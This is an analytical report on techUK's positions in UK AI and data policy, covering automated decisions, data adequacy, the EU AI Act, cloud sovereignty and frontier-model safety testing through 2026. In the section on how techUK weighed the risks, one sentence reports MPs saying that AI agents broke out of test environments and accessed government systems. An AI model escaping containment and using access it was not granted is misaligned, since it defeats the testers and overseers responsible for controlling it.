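Campaigners focused on the significant decisions. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the clause removed the existing right for every decision that did not use special category data, meaning sensitive information such as health records. In *The Data Use and Access Bill*, a briefing for the Open Rights Group, delli Santi (2025) wanted Parliament to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions instead. That would have helped a job applicant whose recruiter glances at a ranking and follows it, without anyone having to argue about whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful.

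techUK did not go that far, but it accepted that AI could amplify existing inequalities and called human review of significant decisions "essential". When the Bill passed, it was Antony Walker, David's deputy, who commented for the association. In techUK's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes*, he said the Act would make the data protection framework "more innovation-friendly, while maintaining strong data protection standards". Much now depends on how the ICO, which began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, interprets "meaningful".

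### Why techUK wanted to keep data adequacy

Data adequacy is the EU's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. It lets a French retailer send customer records to a British software company much as it would to a German one. Without an adequacy finding, the two companies would typically have to adopt standard contractual clauses, which are approved terms that bind the recipient to protect the data, and check that they work in practice. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence alongside Ross, cited government estimates that these clauses would initially cost businesses between £190 million and £460 million, plus further annual costs.

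Ross thought the risk of losing adequacy was very low. The EU had granted it to 15 jurisdictions, and even after the reform Britain's law would be closer to the EU's than any other country's. If a problem arose, he expected the EU to amend its decision rather than withdraw it. Birtwistle had not analysed the question in detail, but he predicted that officials in Brussels would examine the changes to Article 22 and to companies' accountability.

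techUK's written briefing was less relaxed than Ross. It acknowledged that the European Commission had raised concerns about automated decision-making, international transfers and a proposed power for ministers to approve the ICO's codes of practice. techUK urged MPs and peers to support amendments that would limit ministers to non-binding recommendations on the codes. When Labour's Bill dropped even that role, however, techUK said it was disappointed. It also wanted ministers to set strategic priorities for the ICO. It argued that other regulators worked under similar arrangements without losing their autonomy, although a regulator's independence from ministers is one of the things the EU considers when it assesses adequacy.

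The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy status in December 2025, six months after the Act became law, so Ross's forecast has held up so far. The renewal also reflects how much the government left unchanged. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that concern about adequacy kept ministers from a more sweeping overhaul, which limited the advantage Ross wanted. Even so, Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the changes to the rules on automated decisions and on reusing data for AI training as the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

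### The EU AI Act and Butler's objection

Six months before Ross appeared, Katherine Holden had set out techUK's view of the EU AI Act in evidence to the Science and Technology Committee. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked her which countries' approaches Britain should avoid. Holden said the EU's was not necessarily bad, but centralised and inflexible. She said the EU was regulating a definition of AI, whereas Britain was looking at the outcomes AI produces. She added that the Act relied on a "static list" of high-risk uses, which would need updating very often.

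Both criticisms are partly right, but they exaggerate the difference. The Act needs a definition of AI to establish which products it covers, and a bad definition could include ordinary software or miss a new technique. But its heaviest duties depend on what a system is for. The Act treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that recommends films. Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses without a new law, but only within the broad areas the Act already names. A dangerous use in any other field would need new legislation.

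Holden then warned the MPs that the Act would apply to any AI system whose output is used in the EU, wherever its provider is based. Many of techUK's members sold there, and she concluded that British rules needed "a level of alignment" with the EU's. But she also wanted Britain to develop a distinctive "pro-innovation" approach that would attract companies from around the world.

Dawn Butler told Holden there was "a bit of a contradiction" in criticising the EU's approach while calling for international coordination. Holden replied that she was not completely against the EU's approach and that time would tell which was better. She had said earlier that Britain and the EU had similar ethical aims on transparency, explainability, safety and security, and could build on those to align their rules.

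The two aims can be compatible if a product that meets the EU's rules automatically meets Britain's too. A company in Leeds that makes credit-scoring software could then start under Britain's lighter rules and meet the EU's additional requirements when it was ready to sell in Germany. Ross made this argument about data protection, saying that companies could start and grow under a more flexible British law and later move to full GDPR compliance more easily than if the two laws had nothing in common.

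This arrangement mainly benefits companies that sell only in Britain. An exporter has to meet the stricter standard anyway, so it saves little unless it runs two versions of its product. If Britain added its own requirements, the exporter would be worse off than under a single set of rules. Shared ethical aims would not prevent this, because two regulators who both believe in transparency can require different tests and documents. Common standards would help an exporter more than common principles, and Holden did mention the AI Standards Hub, which helps British organisations follow and influence international standards.

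Butler was therefore right that techUK's two requests were in tension, though they are not strictly incompatible. Ross's evidence also suggests that the gains from divergence are limited. A Conservative MP asked him about a claim that some start-ups were choosing the EU over Britain because the EU's technology regulation was further ahead. Ross rejected the claim and said regulation was only a small part of such decisions. He said companies cared about skills, infrastructure, access to markets and the general business environment, including tax. Birtwistle disagreed about the importance of regulation, arguing that Britain would lead internationally only if its rules gave people the protection they expected.

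The EU has since delayed the part of the Act that concerned Holden most. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The company in Leeds has more time to prepare, but it will still need to comply if it wants to sell in Germany.

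### Cloud sovereignty and the £22 billion estimate

By 2026 techUK was putting more weight on the costs of divergence. That September it launched *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026) in Brussels, a report on how much the two economies depend on each other in technology and security. The report described the costs that "continued divergence is already imposing on business". Three years earlier Ross had named data and AI as areas where Britain should diverge.

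EU policy was also diverging from Britain's. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal responds to the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign suppliers of cloud and AI services. Many AI companies use rented cloud computers to train and run their models.

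CADA would sort providers into four tiers of "sovereignty", and only companies owned and controlled from within the EU could reach the highest. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership*, published on 10 November 2026, argued that the scheme treats a company's nationality as a measure of its trustworthiness. It estimated that shutting Britain out of the top tiers would cost the UK economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years.

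techUK produced these figures with its own economic modelling. They assume that the EU adopts the ownership rules and makes no exception for the UK. They leave out what British companies would spend to qualify for the lower tiers, so techUK considers them a likely underestimate. But CADA is still a proposal, and the eventual loss will depend heavily on which customers have to buy from the top tiers. If only a few defence and security bodies must do so, British suppliers will lose much less than if the requirement extends to hospitals and local councils.

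The estimate works out at roughly £4 billion to £4.5 billion a year. techUK says Britain exported £412.8 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, about 36% of them (nearly £149 billion) to the EU. The annual loss would equal about 3% of those EU exports, though this gives only a sense of scale, since a loss to the economy is not the same as a loss of exports.

Other forecasts of CADA's effects vary widely. Peters (2026), writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade body, reported in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* that a study for the association put the cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's own estimate. Rudra (2026) pointed out in *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence* that Amazon, Google and Meta had funded the study through CCIA's European branch. Neither figure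 can be used to check techUK's, which concerns losses to Britain, but the gap between them suggests treating any single forecast with caution, particularly one from an organisation whose members would lose business.

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law share CADA's aims but argue that the proposal would not do enough to reduce Europe's dependence on outside suppliers (University of Amsterdam, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy*, 2026). techUK agrees that reducing this dependence is legitimate and urgent, but thinks restricting trusted partners will not achieve it.

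techUK wants the EU to designate the UK as a trusted third country and to replace nationality tests with technical security checks. Designation would work rather like data adequacy, because British companies would gain access on the strength of the EU's trust in the UK's arrangements. The EU would still judge suppliers partly by where they come from. Technical checks would be more consistent with techUK's argument, but they would also admit secure American providers. Executives from Adobe and HP sit on techUK's board, so some of its own members could benefit. The EU would find technical checks harder to grant, because American companies already dominate most of the software market on which CADA is meant to make Europe less dependent.

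## The Bletchley Park summit and rules for frontier models

The disputes over hiring software, loans and cloud services concern companies that use AI or sell it for a particular purpose. In 2023 ministers also began to worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, brought governments and developers together at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first international summit on AI safety. The developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but no law required them to. By late 2026 two parliamentary committees and at least one leading developer wanted binding rules. techUK had described parts of the problem in detail but had not asked for such rules.

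### What the governments and companies agreed

Matt Clifford, who later wrote the action plan that Labour endorsed, was Sunak's representative for the summit. He explained its purpose to MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Higher spending tended to produce more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a new one could do. If it turned out to be good at planning a biological attack, the public might already have access to it. Clifford was also concerned about systems that do not act as their users intend.

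The 28 countries at the summit, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) said the declaration recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". The declaration covered harms to society and possible catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to build a bioweapon. Clifford admitted that the negotiators had kept it "relatively high-level". The countries also commissioned a report on the state of the science from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and planned further summits in South Korea and France.

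A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to Clifford, the companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He gave two reasons for involving governments: companies do not know enough about secret national security threats to test for them properly, and competition pushes companies to release early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival.

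Clifford said the testers should have access to a model in at least the form the public would get. If people will use it only as a chatbot, the government can test it through the chat window. If they will be able to train it further on their own data, the testers need to try that too, because extra training can bring out dangerous abilities. If the developer plans to publish the whole model, the government has to test all of it. China took no part in this session. Clifford denied any disagreement, and said Chinese and Western companies served separate markets and their governments did not cooperate on security.

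Sunak also turned the government's temporary taskforce on frontier models into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and has never had regulatory powers.

### How techUK weighed the risks

Katherine Holden described techUK's priorities to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee two weeks before the summit. At a techUK round table that morning, people had repeatedly raised deepfakes and misinformation. She called this risk "very live" and thought it probably needed further measures before the next general election. She also mentioned emerging cybersecurity risks. She wanted people who work on AI to have a clear way to escalate their concerns, whether inside a company, at a regulator or in the central function. She did not bring up biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

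Her emphasis was similar to that of Antony Walker, who had advised the government in June to separate immediate risks from long-term and hypothetical ones. Clifford rejected that division, telling MPs that a year was a long time in AI and that they should treat all the risks as short-term. Holden was right that deepfakes needed attention, but Walker's distinction was hard to maintain once capabilities began to change within months. By November 2026 MPs were reporting that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

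David attended the summit and afterwards discussed it with Holden in a recorded conversation. The accompanying written assessment, *AI Safety Summit*, gives techUK's views and attributes none to David. In it, techUK approved of the outcomes and thought ministers would be happy with them, but added that "the proof will be in how these initial agreements and forums develop". It described understanding and reducing the risks as the first step towards using AI's opportunities.

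David's later appearances give only a general idea of his views. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he spoke about the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to techUK's *AI Safety Summit: Day 2*, he stressed its "crucial role in establishing principles for global AI cooperation". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had just launched a framework for monitoring how companies apply the code. That October, he gave a talk on the government's AI action plan. techUK's *National AI Policy Summit 2025* (2025) says the talk covered infrastructure, skills, responsible use, and the challenge of sustaining innovation while addressing regulatory and social concerns. Neither summary mentions catastrophic risk.

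techUK did want smaller firms to take part in these discussions. In February 2024 techUK said it aimed to help "a diverse pool of industry players – including SMEs" shape the government's plans. Before the Seoul summit that May it arranged for over 50 senior people from member companies to meet Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, according to techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024). Small firms have a particular interest in frontier safety because they often build products on models that they cannot inspect. A testing duty limited to the developers of those models would cost most of techUK's members nothing directly and might protect them from faults they could not find themselves.

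### Criticism of the companies' influence

Some critics thought the developers had too much influence at Bletchley. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the computer scientist Peta Masters worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. The concern is serious, because a government that cannot judge a model has to rely on the developer's account of which dangers matter.

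In UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had defended the summit's focus on the greatest potential risks. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, argued afterwards in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that, despite the carping, the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety". Clifford pointed out that the summit had included sessions on bias and other harms to society, and that government testing would end the companies' sole control over safety checks.

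Clifford's last point is a good answer to Masters on expertise, since the Institute could hire people able to challenge a developer's claims. It is weaker on access, because developers could still decide whether to let them in. Walker had asked for academics and civil society to join the summit, which would have broadened the discussion but not solved the access problem.

### The February 2024 proposals

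Three months later, in its response to the White Paper consultation, the government said existing regulators would continue to handle narrow uses of AI, such as software that reads X-rays. Highly capable general-purpose models might need further measures, because regulators understood them least, gaps in the rules were most likely there, and liability was harder to assign. According to techUK, the binding measures that ministers would explore included transparency measures, pre-deployment testing of open models and additional compliance requirements. Ministers promised an update by the end of the year and did not rule out legislation.

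This partly answered Michael Birtwistle's objection that most regulators have no power over a model's developer. But he thought it relied too much on the companies' goodwill. "Only hard rules can incentivise developers and deployers of AI to comply", he said in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*. A law would take a year or more to pass, so he did not want ministers to wait until companies stopped cooperating, or for a disaster like the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters.

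Greg Clark, the Commons committee's chair, was more patient. He thought it wise not to follow the EU in legislating before anyone knew what law was needed. But he said the government would have to speed up if companies ignored the regulators or a gap in regulatory powers emerged.

techUK set out the government's distinction without objecting to it. David's comment on the response did not mention general-purpose models or the possible duties on their developers.

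### Labour's promised bill

Labour criticised the Conservatives that February for having no plan to legislate. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that month the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. More than two years later it had not introduced such a bill. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still telling Parliament that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

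techUK (2026) analysed that year's King's Speech at length. It listed no bill on frontier models and did not ask for one. It welcomed new powers to suspend rules temporarily for trials in regulatory sandboxes, provided that the trials were well designed. Walker said the industry wanted assurance that the bills' "pro-growth ambitions" would survive Parliament.

In 2024 the government asked about a national code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, a much milder measure than a statute. techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new code. They would presumably have had doubts about a statute too, although a law confined to frontier developers would affect fewer of them.

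techUK has been much more positive about the AI Security Institute. Its safety programme helps companies work with the Institute, and Walker's opening remarks at its 2025 ethics summit, as summarised by techUK, credited the Institute with "critical evaluation work on frontier models". Later that month the Institute published its first report on trends, based on tests of more than 30 models over two years. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) presented the findings to members. techUK also summarised the 2026 edition of the international report that began at Bletchley, including its warning that AI's abilities in biological research were advancing faster than governments' ability to control them. The authors thought that a system able to design new medicines could, with minimal changes, design new pathogens.

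### Weeks and years

techUK gave its clearest view of frontier models in 2026, in a response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The FSB had drafted a set of good practices for banks and insurers using AI, and said it had not designed them for the risks of frontier models. In techUK's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the association called this its "main area of concern". Developers were updating frontier models every few weeks, while governance frameworks took years to design and put into effect. techUK wanted the FSB to explain how it would close the gap and to commit to a review by a fixed date.

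techUK was also worried about liability. Suppose a bank buys an application that runs on a rented cloud computer and relies on another company's foundation model, and the application wrongly freezes a customer's account. British financial rules hold a named senior manager at the bank accountable, but the bank's compliance team may not have been able to audit the model fully. techUK said its members' procurement teams found liability in such chains "increasingly unplaceable".

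One of its remedies was insurance. Cyber insurers have made companies improve their security by demanding evidence of it before offering cover, and techUK thought AI insurers could do the same. Insurance could work well for the bank, which can estimate the claims it faces. It would do less about an engineered pathogen, because the damage could exceed what any insurer could pay and the victims would have no contract with the developer.

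The FSB response makes it harder to accept what Holden told the Lords in October 2023. She said that the EU had been left "scrambling around" when generative AI arrived, and that Britain was future-proofing its approach by keeping it flexible. Flexible guidance is quicker to change than a statute, but techUK itself complained in 2026 that voluntary practices could not keep up either.

### The calls for binding rules in 2026

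Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 22 June 2026. His likely successor, Andy Burnham, faced what Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described as major decisions on AI. One of them became urgent when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, declined to give the AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that MPs had summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on whether such testing should be compulsory. Anthropic had broken no law, but Birtwistle had warned in 2024 against waiting for companies to stop cooperating.

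In September a government spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had just called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single statutory oversight body. OpenAI, one of the companies most affected, went further than techUK by backing binding British requirements for the few organisations at the frontier.

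The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted to add emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential and digital services. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that the powers would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. They could stop a system running in Slough, but would be much harder to enforce against one in Texas.

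The government put forward its own amendment on 19 October. It would help ministers find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the amendment gave the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The Commons considered the Lords amendments to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

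techUK supported the Bill's general aims. In a briefing that February, however, techUK (2026) had complained that it left "substantial detail to secondary legislation and guidance". The October amendment is open to the same complaint.

MPs made the fullest case for new law in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They found ten gaps in Britain's framework. The government had not defined which risks were acceptable, could not require access to models and had no general power to halt a dangerous release. Developers had no duty to report incidents or to prove a model safe before releasing it. The MPs praised the Institute's research but stressed that it was not a regulator.

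techUK had already raised several of the same problems. It had promoted independent assurance since 2022, which bears on the MPs' concern that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Its FSB response agreed with them about liability. Holden's request in 2023 for clear ways to escalate concerns anticipated their call to protect whistleblowers, though an employee who uses an internal channel still needs legal protection if the employer retaliates. Compulsory access and the power to stop a release are different, because assurance and insurance cannot provide either. Neither techUK nor David appears to have taken a public position on those two powers, on the peers' amendment or on the September statement.

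techUK's description of the problem has therefore changed more than its proposals since 2023. Holden had wanted a review before regulators got more powers, and suggested that the frontier taskforce could do much of the research. Its successor has since spent years testing models, and the MPs have produced a list of the missing powers. There is still room to disagree about particular powers, but the lack of a review is no longer a strong reason to wait. techUK came close to acknowledging how much had changed in the programme for its ethics summit on 2 December, where techUK asked whether the events of the summer were "a watershed moment or a wake up call" and what the digital ethics community had missed.

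### Burnham's G20 plan

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing four days after that summit. He argued on the BBC that frontier development was concentrated in the US and China, and that a law passed by Britain alone could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He spoke after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister, as Constantin noted in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

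The risk Reynolds described is real, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and has less leverage over foreign developers. But he was defending the public's access to new products, while the MPs were worried about the Institute's access to them before they go on sale. Voluntary cooperation had already failed to secure that early access in Anthropic's case.

Burnham has instead proposed acting internationally. At the United Nations in September, he said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. This is close to what techUK has long wanted. In 2023, Holden had compared AI to climate change because one country's efforts would achieve little if others allowed the same harm. David had praised the Hiroshima process for similar reasons.

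However, Burnham's approach was based on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then each applied them at home. If he succeeds, Britain will still need to decide whether to make the standards compulsory, and techUK will have to say whether it supports that. An agreement may also take a long time. Hours before Burnham spoke, President Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Most of the Western companies whose models Britain wants to test are American.
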